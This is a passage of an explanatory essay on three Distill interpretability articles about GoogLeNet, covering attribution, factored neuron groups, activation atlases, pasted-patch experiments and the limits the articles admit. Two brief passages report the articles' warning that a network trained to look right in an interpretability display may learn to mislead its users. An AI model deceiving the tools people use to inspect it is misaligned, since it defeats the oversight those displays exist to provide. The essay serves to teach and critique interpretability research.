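|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | −0.40 | 1.63 | Labrador |
| B | 1.24 | −0.27 | 1.51 | Labrador |
| C | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 | Labrador |
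| D | −0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 | Tiger cat |
| E | −1.24 | 0.30 | 1.54 | Tiger cat |
| F | −0.43 | 1.29 | 1.72 | Tiger cat |

The letters are added here because the figure identifies the channels only by their synthetic images. According to the caption, several floppy ear detectors seem to matter for the dog, and pointy ears for the cat.

The net evidence is the difference between the two scores, apart from rounding. This is a sensible measure because the ratio of two class probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the linear approximation were exact, silencing channel A would divide the odds of "Labrador retriever" against "tiger cat" by e^1.63, or about 5.

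But the figure's heading describes these channels as the ones that most support each label, which can mislead. Channel E has more net evidence for "tiger cat" than channel D, but it adds only 0.30 to the "tiger cat" logit. Most of its net evidence comes from lowering the "Labrador retriever" logit by 1.24. A learner who looks only at the picture and the net score will think E detects something typical of tiger cats, when it may detect something unlike a Labrador. Channel C supports both labels, though it supports "tiger cat" only slightly. The figure prints the separate scores, so a teacher only has to make sure students read them.

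Another figure traces the "Labrador retriever" label back from mixed4d to mixed3b and shows three of the 480 to 528 channels in each layer. Building Blocks acknowledges that it would take a person hours to examine the many channels with small effects. Together, those channels could matter a great deal. The three channels in the table that favour the dog add 3.78 to its logit, while 525 others averaging 0.01 each would add 5.25.

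### From a hundred thousand neurons to six groups

Showing individual neurons would avoid both kinds of sum, but mixed4d has 196 × 528 = 103,488 of them. Building Blocks uses matrix factorization to look for a better division. It flattens the cube into a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then approximates the table as a sum of a few simple patterns.

A simple pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. For example, a layer with two positions and two channels might have the activations

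[2, 4; 1, 2] = [2; 1] × [1, 2]

where semicolons separate the rows. The row (1, 2) describes what the group consists of: channel 2 fires twice as strongly as channel 1. The column (2, 1) describes where the group is active: twice as strongly at the first position as at the second. Multiplying them gives back all four activations, so this group describes the table perfectly.

A real photograph needs more than one group, and the groups reproduce the table with some error. Six groups for mixed4d take 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 1/24 as many as the table. More importantly, the reader has only six groups to look at, each with a map of where it is active and a synthetic image of what it consists of.

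The article uses non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in the rows or columns. This constraint suits GoogLeNet's activations, which are never negative, and it also makes the groups easier to interpret. Suppose the puppy's position has activations (3, 1) and the kitten's has (1, 3). Without the constraint, a factorization might describe both as an average of (2, 2), plus (1, −1) for the puppy and minus (1, −1) for the kitten. That is correct, but the second pattern means "puppy rather than kitten", which is hard to draw. With the constraint, the factorization can use (3, 1) for one group and (1, 3) for the other. Olah and his coauthors say the constraint makes the groups less efficient but, in their experience, more meaningful and independent. They give no measurements for this.

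Building Blocks calculates attribution for groups as it does for neurons. It multiplies the group's part of each activation by the corresponding gradient, then adds the results over all positions and channels. If the gradients for the four activations in the small table were 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, the group's score would be 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × −0.3 = 1.0.

The neuron-groups notebook from Lucid applies this to the puppy and kitten, with six groups sorted from left to right by where they are most active. The two leftmost groups add about 3.75 and 3.76 to the "Labrador retriever" logit and slightly lower the "tiger cat" logit. The rightmost group lowers the Labrador logit by 2.12 and raises the tiger cat logit by 0.77. The third group lowers the Labrador logit by 1.20 and the tiger cat logit by 1.98, so it favours the Labrador only because it lowers the tiger cat logit more. Six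 scores per label are easy to compare, and they describe both where the evidence is and what it consists of, which a list of positions or channels could not do.

The number of groups is a choice, and the notebook gives no reason for using six for the animals and five for a photograph of flowers. Using fewer groups puts unrelated detectors together, while using more may split a single ear across several groups. Any activation that the factorization doesn't reproduce also gets no score, even if it mattered for the label.

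### Why the groups don't transfer to another photograph

The factorization finds channels that fire together in one photograph but may not in another. In the small example, channel 2 is always twice as active as channel 1. If another photograph had a position with activations (5, 0), the closest multiple of the group (1, 2) would be (1, 2) itself, which describes that position very poorly. The article therefore computes new groups for every photograph. A learner can't take the "floppy ear group" from the puppy and look for it in a different dog, although the floppy ear channels stay the same.

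Building Blocks mentions searching for directions that are meaningful across many images as an exciting alternative. Gorton later did this by training sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's activations. Gorton took activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet training image and trained until the autoencoders had processed 5 billion vectors, so each feature can appear in any photograph. This takes far more work than factoring one table, but it allows comparisons between photographs.

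The groups also depend on which numbers go into the table. Groups based on activations describe what the network detected, those based on gradients describe what would change its output, and those based on attributions describe what produced the present output. Suppose a grass channel has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0, while a pointy ear channel has an activation of 0 and a gradient of −0.9. Grass would be prominent in the groups based on activations, and the pointy ear in those based on gradients. Neither would appear in the groups based on attributions, because activation times gradient is zero for both. The article's figure uses activations, so a large group in it may have had no influence on the label.

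Gradients and attributions can be negative, so non-negative factorization doesn't work on them directly. Building Blocks mentions that one can change the matrix given to standard factorization software or write custom tools.

Building Blocks connects groups in two layers, mixed4a and mixed4d, by adapting the table it factors. Factoring the layers separately can give groups that don't fit together, such as an early group that contributes a little to every later group. To prevent this, Building Blocks splits each activation in the earlier layer among the later groups, in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups is split into 4 and 2. It then factors this wider table and merges the duplicated channels. The figure connects eight groups in mixed4a to six in mixed4d and then to the labels, with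 separate colours for positive and negative influence.

Because the method takes the absolute value, an early group can belong with a later group that it suppresses. The method also tends to split a channel into separate groups when the channel has different effects in different places. Olah and his coauthors say they aren't confident this is the best approach and expect that something better may replace it.

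### A grammar for displays

By this point the article has introduced so many displays that a reader may lose track of how they are related. Olah and his coauthors describe them all with a grammar. A display shows some content, such as activations or attributions, in some style of presentation, such as synthetic images or a heat map. The content belongs to a substrate, which is one or more layers and the way the designer divides them. Operations can filter the content or carry it to another substrate.

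The opening figure combines these parts in three steps. Its substrate is mixed4d, divided into channels, and synthetic images show what each channel detects. An operation then filters the channels by their attribution to the two labels, leaving the six in the table above. Pointing at a channel adds a heat map of its activations over the photograph.

The same terms also fit the other displays:

| Display | Content | Presentation | Substrate | Operation |
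|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel saliency map | Attribution | Heat map | Input layer, by pixel | None |
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Synthetic images and bars | Hidden layer, by neuron | Sort by activation |
| Opening figure | Attribution and activations | Synthetic images, scores and heat maps | mixed4d, by channel | Filter by attribution to two labels |
| Neuron groups | Activations and attribution | Synthetic images, maps and scores | mixed4d, by factored group | Factor the activations |

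The table shows how limited the ordinary saliency map is, and changing one cell suggests a new display. For example, a designer could keep the opening figure but replace its channels with groups. Olah and his coauthors use the grammar this way to propose displays they hadn't built. A display with dataset examples as its substrate could show which training photographs most caused the floppy ear detectors to fire, or most caused those detectors to raise the "Labrador retriever" logit.

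*Building Blocks* also suggests adding the network's weights as a substrate, so that people could correct how a network reaches a decision and not only the decision. It warns that a network trained to look right in such a display might learn to fool the display's users. A later Distill article, *Visualizing Weights*, applied many of the methods from *Building Blocks* to weights, but to study them rather than to correct the network.

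The grammar gives no way to tell good displays from bad ones. A heat map of gradients over factored groups fits the grammar but may confuse everyone who sees it. Building Blocks says that designers should judge a display by its goal, for example whether it should emphasise what the network detects or keep the amount of information manageable. It reports no study in which readers used the displays and then answered questions about the network.

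### Hovering, clicking and the vocabulary

Most of these figures need to be interactive because their data would not fit on a page. A static figure could show the top classes for a few chosen positions, but the reader would have to trust the choice. When readers can point at any position, they can check whether the ear in the caption is a representative example. They can also find things like the tennis ball themselves, which is likely to be more memorable than reading about them.

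Pointing at parts of a figure also teaches the structure of the cube. A reader who selects a channel and sees its heat map appear on the puppy learns that a channel has a value at every position. Selecting a position brings up a list of channels, which teaches that a position has a value for every channel. Clicking from a channel in mixed4d to its strongest supporters in mixed4c makes a chain of influence easier to follow, because the reader chooses each link. Static copies such as Koop's slides lose this interaction. The opening figure still has the label "hover for attribution maps", but no map appears, so students see which channels mattered but not where they fired.

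However, hovering only reveals numbers that the software has computed. A reader can't cover the ear, silence a channel or replace the kitten, so the displays can't confirm that an attribution of 1.22 predicts the effect of such a change. They can easily seem like an experiment because they respond at once to every cursor movement. For a real test, an instructor could ask students to use the notebooks to set one channel in mixed4d to zero and compare the change in the logit with the channel's attribution.

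The vocabulary is a greater obstacle than the mathematics. The rule for attribution is one multiplication, but the text around it uses "reify", "canonical examples", "substrate", "atoms" and "information scent", a term from research on how people search for information. *Summary of Paper*, a set of slides by Fang, a student at the University of Virginia, defines "semantic", "canonical" and "reify" before introducing neural networks. It defines "semantic" as relating to language, which is a normal dictionary definition but misleading here, because a semantic dictionary is meant to avoid reducing neurons to words. The article uses "semantic" to mean something closer to "meaningful".

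Later in the same slides, Fang writes about which datasets caused the floppy ear detector to fire, while the article refers to individual examples from a dataset. One student's notes are only slight evidence, but both slips involve terms the article doesn't define plainly. An instructor could introduce the display as a table of pictures and strengths and let students use it on the puppy before telling them its name.

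## How does an activation atlas map a whole layer, and what did its authors find with it?

The groups of channels that *Building Blocks* computes are specific to each photograph. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues instead collected activation vectors from a million photographs and arranged them on one map, the activation atlas.

The atlas also gives a practical way to choose which directions in activation space to draw, a question the 2017 article left open. It draws the combinations of neurons that photographs actually activate. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters can spell any English word, but you can learn very little from a list of them about which words people use. Andrej Karpathy had already arranged images by a network's activations in 2014, but his display showed the photographs themselves,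 so viewers had to guess which shared features led to similar activations.

### From a million photographs to a map

The procedure for one layer goes like this:

1. Run a million ImageNet training photographs, chosen at random, through GoogLeNet.
2. From each photograph, keep the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges. In mixed4c the vector has 512 numbers.
3. Estimate how much this vector contributed to each of the 1,000 logits, using the activation-times-gradient rule from *Building Blocks*.
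4. Use UMAP to place all the vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together.
5. Lay a grid over the plane and average the activation vectors in each cell.
6. Make a synthetic image for each average.
7. Average the attributions in each cell, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

A cell combines patches from many photographs, such as the ears of several hundred dogs. Its label is an estimate of the class those patches contributed to, and often doesn't describe what the cell shows. A cell that shows bare ground may be labeled "ant", because ants tend to be photographed on the ground.

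*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that uses Lucid, reproduces the method on a smaller scale. It takes 100,000 vectors from mixed4c, lays a 20-by-20 grid over them, and leaves a cell blank if it holds ten vectors or fewer. An even spread would put 250 in each cell. The notebook measures similarity by the angle between vectors and ignores their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical. The map therefore sorts patches by the mixture of things the network detected in them, regardless of how strongly it detected them.

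### Which distances on the map mean something?

The atlas article uses two algorithms to flatten activation vectors onto a plane. The older one, t-SNE, comes from *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). It converts the distances between points into similarities, then moves the points on the plane until their similarities match the original ones as well as possible.

UMAP works in two phases, as McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) explain in *UMAP*. It first links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

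w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance from the point to the neighbour, ρ is the distance to its nearest neighbour, and σ is the value that makes the point's weights add up to log₂ k. In the second phase, UMAP lays the points out on the plane, pulling linked points together according to the weights of their links and pushing randomly chosen points apart.

Suppose k = 4 and a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their weights, which must add up to 2, are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A point in an emptier region, with neighbours at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40, gets the same weights, so the two neighbourhoods may look equally crowded on the map even though one is ten times as spread out. Points that aren't near neighbours have no link, so little in the procedure keeps distant regions at the right distance from each other.

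So cells next to each other in the atlas usually hold similar activations, but the distance between the fruit and the text may mean nothing. The horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning either. McInnes and colleagues add that UMAP can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations in the stars, and that its output differs from run to run.

Distill had already published a guide to these problems for t-SNE. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) ran the algorithm on simple data where the right answer was known. Two clusters came out about the same size even though one was ten times as dispersed as the other, and 500 random points formed convincing clumps at one setting. Johnson also coauthored the atlas article, but it doesn't cite the guide. A course should assign the two together.

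Researchers need the warning too. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 136 papers on visual data analysis used such maps. They found that researchers often used them to judge how far apart clusters were, although both algorithms show neighbours and clusters well but distance and density poorly.

### An objective that favours direction

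To draw an activation vector v, *Building Blocks* maximizes its dot product with h, the activation vector of the image under construction. The dot product has a weakness, because an image can score well by exciting the network strongly in roughly the right direction. The atlas uses a different objective:

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

This equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Let v be (1, 0), and compare two images with activations (3, 4) and (2.5, 0). The first has the larger dot product, 3 compared with 2.5, although most of its activation is in the second channel, where v is zero. Its cosine similarity is 3/5, so its score drops to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 with n = 1 and to 0.39 with n = 4. The second image's activation has the same direction as v, so its score stays at 2.5 for any n.

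Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), who use the same objective on GoogLeNet in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, explain that maximizing cosine similarity alone could fail because it ignores length. An image with activations of (0.01, 0) would get a perfect score while barely exciting the network. The dot product in the formula rules out such images.

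Carter and colleagues also found that "whitening" the activations, which compensates for some directions varying more than others, can improve the pictures, though they say they don't fully understand why. In the notebook, whitening multiplies v by the inverse of a matrix that records the average product of each pair of channels. Suppose two unrelated channels have typical activations of 10 and 1. Their average squares are 100 and 1, so whitening turns v = (10, 1) into (0.1, 1). An image that reproduces the original activations then scores 10 × 0.1 = 1 on the first channel and 1 × 1 = 1 on the second. Without whitening it would score 100 and 1, and the second channel would have almost no effect on the search.

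A student who wants to study the effect of n should check the notebook's code first. The code sets n to 4. Its "cosine similarity" averages over the 512 channels instead of summing and doesn't divide by the length of v, so the result is the true cosine times ‖v‖/512. The code then replaces any value below 0.1 with 0.1. If the whitened v is shorter than 51.2, the value is 0.1 for every image, and the objective is the dot product times a constant.

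### A tour of mixed4c

The full atlas of mixed4c is overwhelming at first, so Carter and colleagues guide the reader through it. They start at the top left with animal heads, shown mostly as generic mammal parts such as eyes, fur and noses. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below the heads, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then ground with no animal on it. The ground turns into beaches and finally into open water.

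The water cells support the labels "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", although no animal is visible in them. The network apparently uses the same activations as evidence for "seashore" and for animals that live in the sea. It doesn't separate lakes from oceans at this layer.

The other side of the map shows many kinds of text, which would help with classes such as "menu" and "book jacket". People appear above the text. Very few ImageNet classes are about people, but many of the photographs include them, so these cells support classes for things that people hold, wear or do, including "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The skin colour in these cells is quite uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs. The map reveals a pattern that readers would not think to look for in a list of 1,000 class names.

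The tour also follows paths across the map. Along one path the number of fruits grows, and along another a single person becomes a crowd. A third goes from water to a beach to rocky cliffs, and a fourth, in the plant region, goes from sharp leaves to blurred ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that the network could use blur to judge size, since a close-up of an insect tends to have a blurrier background than a photograph of a monkey.

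These paths are the least reliable part of the tour. The authors drew them on the finished map and caution that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth among the original 512-dimensional vectors. The crowd example shows that the layer has different activations for one person and for many, but not that it represents the number of people on a continuous scale.

### How a class takes shape across layers

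Comparing atlases of several layers shows how the evidence for a class develops. For "cabbage", the relevant cells in mixed3b show nonspecific textures. In mixed4c they show leaves that, according to Carter's Google blog post, could belong to any plant. In mixed5b the leaves curl into round heads that are clearly cabbages.

In the "sandbar" example, sand and water occupy separate cells in mixed4c, and both strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell shows the two together. Carter and colleagues describe this as a new concept formed from old ones, but part of the explanation may be simpler. A position in mixed5b covers much more of the photograph than one in mixed4c, so it will often take in both the sand and the water. To show that the network has learned something specific about the combination, one would want a detector that responds much more to sand beside water than to either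 alone.

The atlases also seem to change shape from layer to layer. A vague "mammalian" area in mixed4a separates into animals and people in mixed4b, with fruit and other food emerging between them. By mixed4c the map has many small "peninsulas". The pictures in the cells support the idea that later layers are more specialised. The peninsulas are weaker evidence, because the outline of a UMAP layout depends on its settings. McInnes and colleagues note that linking each point to fewer neighbours tends to break the data into many small pieces.

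Activation Atlas examines the "fireboat" class most closely. It fades out every cell that contributes little to the "fireboat" logit, which in mixed4d leaves three clusters that look like windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so windows alone can't identify a fireboat. When the authors faded the same atlas for "streetcar", they found that the background distinguishes the two classes, with water behind fireboats and buildings behind streetcars.

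This is a plausible account of how a network could recognise a fireboat without a fireboat detector in the middle layers. However, the example was selected, as the article acknowledges, and the account relies on a linear estimate of each cell's effect. Nobody tested it by removing the crane from a photograph and checking whether the logit fell. Readers can, however, explore the atlas for many other classes and layers, including the cells that count against a class.

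### Maps for one class, and for two

Fading the cells irrelevant to a class leaves the others in place on the full map, but those may be few and scattered. A class activation atlas removes the irrelevant vectors and lays out the rest again. Carter and colleagues generally got better results from t-SNE for this new layout, perhaps because there are far fewer vectors.

Activation Atlas describes two ways of choosing which vectors to keep when mapping a single class. Filtering by rank keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps it if its support for the chosen class is large, even when it supports another class more. Suppose a fish vector contributes 0.8 to "snorkel" and 1.5 to the class for that fish, while a patch of dim water contributes 0.1 to "snorkel" and less to everything else. Filtering by rank keeps only the water, while filtering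 by magnitude with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the fish. Magnitude is therefore more useful to a reader who wants to see what the network associates with a class, such as fish with snorkelling.

The single-class atlases are among the easiest displays to read in the three articles. Carter's blog post shows one for "red fox", with pointy ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow in the background. The one for "ibex" has horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. The atlas for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably because artichokes bloom if left to grow.

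To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plot the vectors for both together. A vector's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE sets its vertical position. The horizontal axis therefore has a definite meaning, unlike either axis of the full atlas. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", clear tubes appear on the snorkel side. The scuba side shows shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic that strongly supports "steam locomotive".

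### Pasting a baseball onto a whale

A steam locomotive has no business in a comparison of divers, and this oddity prompted the experiment. If the network really counts that metallic thing as evidence for "scuba diver", then a small picture of a locomotive pasted onto a photograph of a snorkeller should move the network's answer toward "scuba diver". Carter and colleagues tried it, and it did. They describe three such cases in detail:

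| Photograph | Pasted picture | Answer moves toward | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Steam locomotive | Scuba diver | The network uses its locomotive detectors to find air tanks |
| Grey whale | Baseball | Great white shark | Red stitching looks like a shark's teeth and pink mouth |
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | More of the training photographs of woks contain noodles |

Activation Atlas attributes the effect of the baseball and the locomotive to one detector serving two things that happen to look alike. The noodles work because they really do go with woks, although putting them in a frying pan doesn't make it a wok. OpenAI singles out this case because the network relies on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it, as a network might when making a decision that treats people unfairly.

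The size of the pasted picture also matters. A small baseball changes the top label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changes it to "baseball". Noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the other patches lowered the scores for the original labels of their images. This was partly predictable from the display, because the noodles lay closer to the middle than the other two objects, and the difference between the classes is smaller there.

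Single photographs could be lucky choices, so Schubert ran a larger test. Each comparison used ten patches, including the example above, on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the network's answer to the predicted class in about two in five images. The rate rose to about half when the researchers could choose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each image. According to OpenAI, the noodle patch succeeded 45 percent of the time, and some other patches succeeded as often as 93 percent.

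Choosing the corner brings only a modest gain, which suggests that success depends mostly on the photograph. If each corner had an independent 40 percent chance of working, at least one of the four would work on 87 percent of the images, but the actual figure is about half. GoogLeNet is probably already close to classifying some of the whales as sharks, but not others.

A patch could also work just by hiding part of the whale, so Carter and colleagues compared each patch with a patch of random noise covering the same area. This is the right control for that effect, but it doesn't show that the object has to be a baseball, since an orange or a clock might also change the network's output more than noise does. Pasting in a few unrelated objects of the same size would show whether they work too.

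Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) later provided some reassurance on this point in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, which studied a different network, ResNet50. As a baseline, they pasted small photographs of a randomly chosen target class onto random images, and the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24 percent. So an arbitrary pasted photograph rarely forces a particular answer, at least when the two classes are unrelated. Whales and sharks are more alike, so a pasted photograph may more easily change the answer from one to the other.

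Casper and colleagues also designed their own pastes. They used software to generate patches that made ResNet50 mistake bees for flies, noticed coloured circles in the patches, and guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect. When they pasted one in, the network went from 55 percent confidence in "bee" to 97 percent confidence in "fly". They place the atlas article among the few earlier works that had tested an interpretation of a network in this way.

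### Why this is the best evidence in the three articles

Most claims in the three articles rest on someone looking at a picture and describing it. The lesson about fur and dogs' heads went further, because new images overturned a first guess, but the second guess was checked only against photographs that already excited the unit. The patch experiment used a display to make a prediction about images that didn't exist yet. That prediction could have failed, since the network could have kept classifying the image as "grey whale", and patches did fail in about three out of five cases. A learner can get more from a success rate like this than from another well-chosen picture, because the rate includes the failures.

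Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their patches work far less reliably than adversarial patches, which software optimizes to force a chosen label on almost any photograph. They find their own patches interesting because people devised them by understanding the network. They tested only one network, and they warn that not every class comparison reveals such a patch and that some pictures in the atlas work better as patches than others, while some may have no effect. A reader therefore can't tell from the success rates how often a suspicious cell leads to a working patch.

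The experiment also gives better evidence that adding a baseball can push the classification of a whale toward "great white shark" than that this happens because the stitching resembles teeth. The white leather or the round outline might be responsible instead. A student could test this by pasting in a baseball with its stitching painted over, and then the stitching alone on a grey square.

It is also unclear how much the synthetic images contributed, because the atlas's attributions already pointed to "baseball", "steam locomotive" and "carbonara", a noodle dish. Someone who saw only these class names could have proposed the same three patches. Students could test this by splitting into two groups, one seeing only the pictures and the other only the labels, and counting whose patches change more of the network's classifications.

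## Which limits do the articles admit, and where does a learner meet them?

Distill's peer reviewers use a worksheet to score from 1 to 5 how critically an article evaluates its limitations. The worksheet also includes a question about how easily a lay person would understand them. Conjecture is welcome as long as the author clearly presents it as conjecture. The worksheet doesn't cover where the limitations appear, but a reader who stops halfway or only plays with the figures may never reach them.

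All three articles discuss their limits fairly openly. The table lists the main limits they admit, roughly in the order a reader meets them, and identifies each article by year.

| Article | Admission | Strength | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One image may show only one facet of a neuron | A clear warning | Main text |
| 2017 | Neurons may be the wrong units | Tentative | Main text, end of a section |
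| 2017 | The random directions shown were hand-picked | Plain fact | Figure caption |
| 2017 | The authors have almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions | Blunt | Main text, end of a section |
| 2017 | Feature visualization alone will never suffice | Absolute | Conclusion |
| 2018 | The displays are speculative | Plain, without reasons | Opening |
| 2018 | GoogLeNet's neurons seem unusually meaningful | Plain, cause unknown | Opening and side note |
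| 2018 | Sums by position or channel lose important information | Strong | Main text |
| 2018 | A network trained through a display may fool its users | A possibility | Brackets and side note |
| 2018 | Neurons and attribution may not be reliable | Discussed, with replies | Section near the end |
| 2019 | The map shows only what the sample contains | Firm | Opening, and again after the conclusion |
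| 2019 | The paths exist only on the finished map | Firm | Main text |
| 2019 | The fireboat and streetcar examples were cherry-picked | Plain fact | Brackets in the main text |
| 2019 | Atlases of two networks can't be compared | Strong | Conclusion |
| 2019 | Combinations are lost, layers don't line up, and settings matter | Firm | Notes after the conclusion |

### Caveats that lead to the next topic

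*Feature Visualization* has no section on limitations. Its main caveats come at the ends of sections, where they introduce the next topic. The discussion of varied images ends with a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and suggests that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. The article then turns to combinations of neurons, or directions, and ends that discussion by admitting that little is known about which directions are meaningful. It adds that its figures show a few directions interacting, while a real network has hundreds.

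This order helps learners because they meet each limit next to an example of it, but it can also give them the impression that the next section solves the problem. The article never solves the problem of choosing directions, for example. The next section is about noise, and the question of which units to study comes up again only in the conclusion's list of open issues.

The conclusion also contains the sentence with "never", which is a weaker caveat than it sounds. It means only that feature visualization is incomplete, and an incomplete account can still be right about what it covers. The earlier warning that a genuine example can still mislead is more serious for a beginner, because a clear picture can lead to a wrong guess. Geirhos and colleagues even quote the "never" sentence in an appendix on researchers' hopes for the method. The placement is fair, since the sentence before it in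 the conclusion calls feature visualization one of the most promising directions in the field.

An essay on the website of the Explainable Intelligent Systems project, also titled *Feature Visualization*, describes a limitation missing from the 2017 article. Researchers adjusted the method as well as the images and kept the changes that made the images more intelligible to them. The essay compares this to exploratory analysis in psychology, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the researcher chose the procedure after seeing results. On this view, clear pictures can't confirm that a network's neurons are intelligible, since the method was built to produce clear pictures.

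Schubert's appendix partly answers this. Most of its pictures for mixed5b are nonsensical, so the tuning didn't make everything look meaningful. It is harder to answer the essay's other point, that the remedies for noise remove fine patterns that the neurons respond to strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say these patterns activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life, but according to the essay, nobody had conclusively shown that photographs lack them.

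### Why GoogLeNet?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* admits in one clause of its opening that GoogLeNet's neurons seem unusually meaningful, and a side note invites readers to try the code on other networks. Neither of the other articles admits this. *Feature Visualization* doesn't explain its choice of network, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduces GoogLeNet as the winner of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Someone who reads only one of those two could easily take GoogLeNet for a typical network.

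The choice of GoogLeNet affects nearly all the figures, while the hand-picked directions affect only one. GoogLeNet may look good because its neurons are more meaningful than those of other networks, or because the method suits it better. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers had mostly tuned the settings for feature visualization on GoogLeNet.

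Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also used human participants to compare nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which supports the caveat. However, when the participants learned about a unit from photographs instead of synthetic images, most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. So GoogLeNet's neurons may be fairly ordinary and its synthetic images unusually good. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers adjusted only the most important settings for each network and otherwise kept choices made with GoogLeNet in mind.

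### Does a neuron keep one meaning?

Olah and his coauthors open *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by calling their displays speculative and promising to discuss reliability in one place at the end. This keeps the explanations of the displays simple, but a reader uses every display before learning the main reasons to doubt it. They do raise one doubt earlier, in the middle of the article, where they write that no attribution method is clearly right and that all the existing ones are probably somewhat wrong. In the same paragraph, they say that the choice of method doesn't matter for the article.

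The promised section, "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?", covers whether neurons have a consistent meaning across photographs and whether attribution is sound. The first question includes whether a synthetic image shows a neuron's meaning accurately, since a neuron could respond to the same thing in every photograph while its synthetic image is misleading.

As evidence that neurons have consistent meanings, Olah and his coauthors cite earlier research, including the arithmetic with word vectors, and their own study of GoogLeNet. A side note lists what they did to check the neurons:

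- They made the synthetic images without a learned prior, so that what appears in an image is causally linked to the neuron's firing.
- They looked at a range of photographs that make the neuron fire.
- They used the diversity term to look for different images that also excite it.

The word vectors are weak support, because they concern directions in a language model, while the displays mostly use single neurons in an image classifier. Two of the three checks rely on synthetic images, whose accuracy is part of what is being checked. The photographs are a more independent check, but a person still has to decide what they have in common.

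The article also gives no figure for how many of GoogLeNet's neurons have a clean meaning. Many seem to match meaningful ideas, but many others, including the polysemantic ones, don't. A learner therefore can't tell whether a neuron in a semantic dictionary has a 90 percent or a 50 percent chance of being clean. Olah and his coauthors suggest that a display could show several images for a polysemantic neuron, or use other directions in activation space that separate its meanings. These are sensible ideas, but the article's semantic dictionary still shows one picture per neuron.

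They also concede that adversarial examples can fool a feature detector just as they fool a whole network. They reply that a detector can be useful without being flawless, and that its mistakes can be interesting. This is true, but a detector's usefulness depends on how often it misfires. Suppose 100 of 10,000 image patches show a floppy ear, and a detector fires on 90 of them and on only 1 percent of the other 9,900, which is 99 patches. Both rates look excellent, but fewer than half of the patches that make the detector fire show a floppy ear. The article doesn't report such rates for any of its detectors.

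### Is attribution sound?

Building Blocks acknowledges research suggesting that many attribution methods are unreliable. It also raises the possibility that attribution itself is flawed, since the credit for an input can depend on which input rises first, as in the earlier example of a × b. It suggests that a display could show how much this order matters. That would help with individual cases, but if the order usually mattered, there would be little left for attribution to measure.

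Their best argument is about adjacent layers, where the connection is essentially a weighted sum. Suppose a detector computes 2a + 3b, with a = 2 and b = 1. Then a contributes 4 and b contributes 3 to the total of 7, whichever rises first. The connection isn't exactly linear because the network replaces a negative total with zero.

The articles mention one technicality, correlated inputs. If a and b are two ear detectors that always fire together, their credits of 4 and 3 are calculated correctly. But each credit describes what would happen if one detector stopped firing while the other continued, which may not happen for any photograph.

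The argument covers less of the article than it seems to. Each of GoogLeNet's named layers contains several steps, so even mixed4c and mixed4d aren't strictly adjacent. Some routes between them pass through two sets of detectors in a row, and another includes max pooling. The opening figure attributes the labels to channels in mixed4d, and three more named layers lie between mixed4d and the logits.

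For these longer distances, Olah and his coauthors rely on their experience that attribution between high-level features and the output is much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, and they conclude that the order of the inputs isn't a dominating concern. They may well be right, but they give no measurement, and being more consistent than pixel attribution is a low standard if pixel attribution is as unreliable as the research they cite suggests.

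### Accurate displays that still mislead

The trust section also sets the standard that using a display shouldn't lead people to false conclusions about the network. Olah and his coauthors note that Mackinlay proposed a similar principle for data visualization. By this standard, a display can fail even if every number in it is correct, for example if a reader sees a channel listed as evidence for "tiger cat" and wrongly concludes that it detects tiger cats.

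The articles admit that their displays could be better, and they call for research that combines machine learning with the study of how people use computers. An instructor could easily test how well a display works by showing students the opening figure, asking which label's score would rise most if a certain channel were turned off, and comparing their answers with what the network does.

An earlier passage on human feedback contains the more serious warning, in brackets, that a network trained to look right in a display may learn to mislead its users. The article explains in a side note that such training is possible because nearly all the techniques are differentiable, so gradients can pass back through them.

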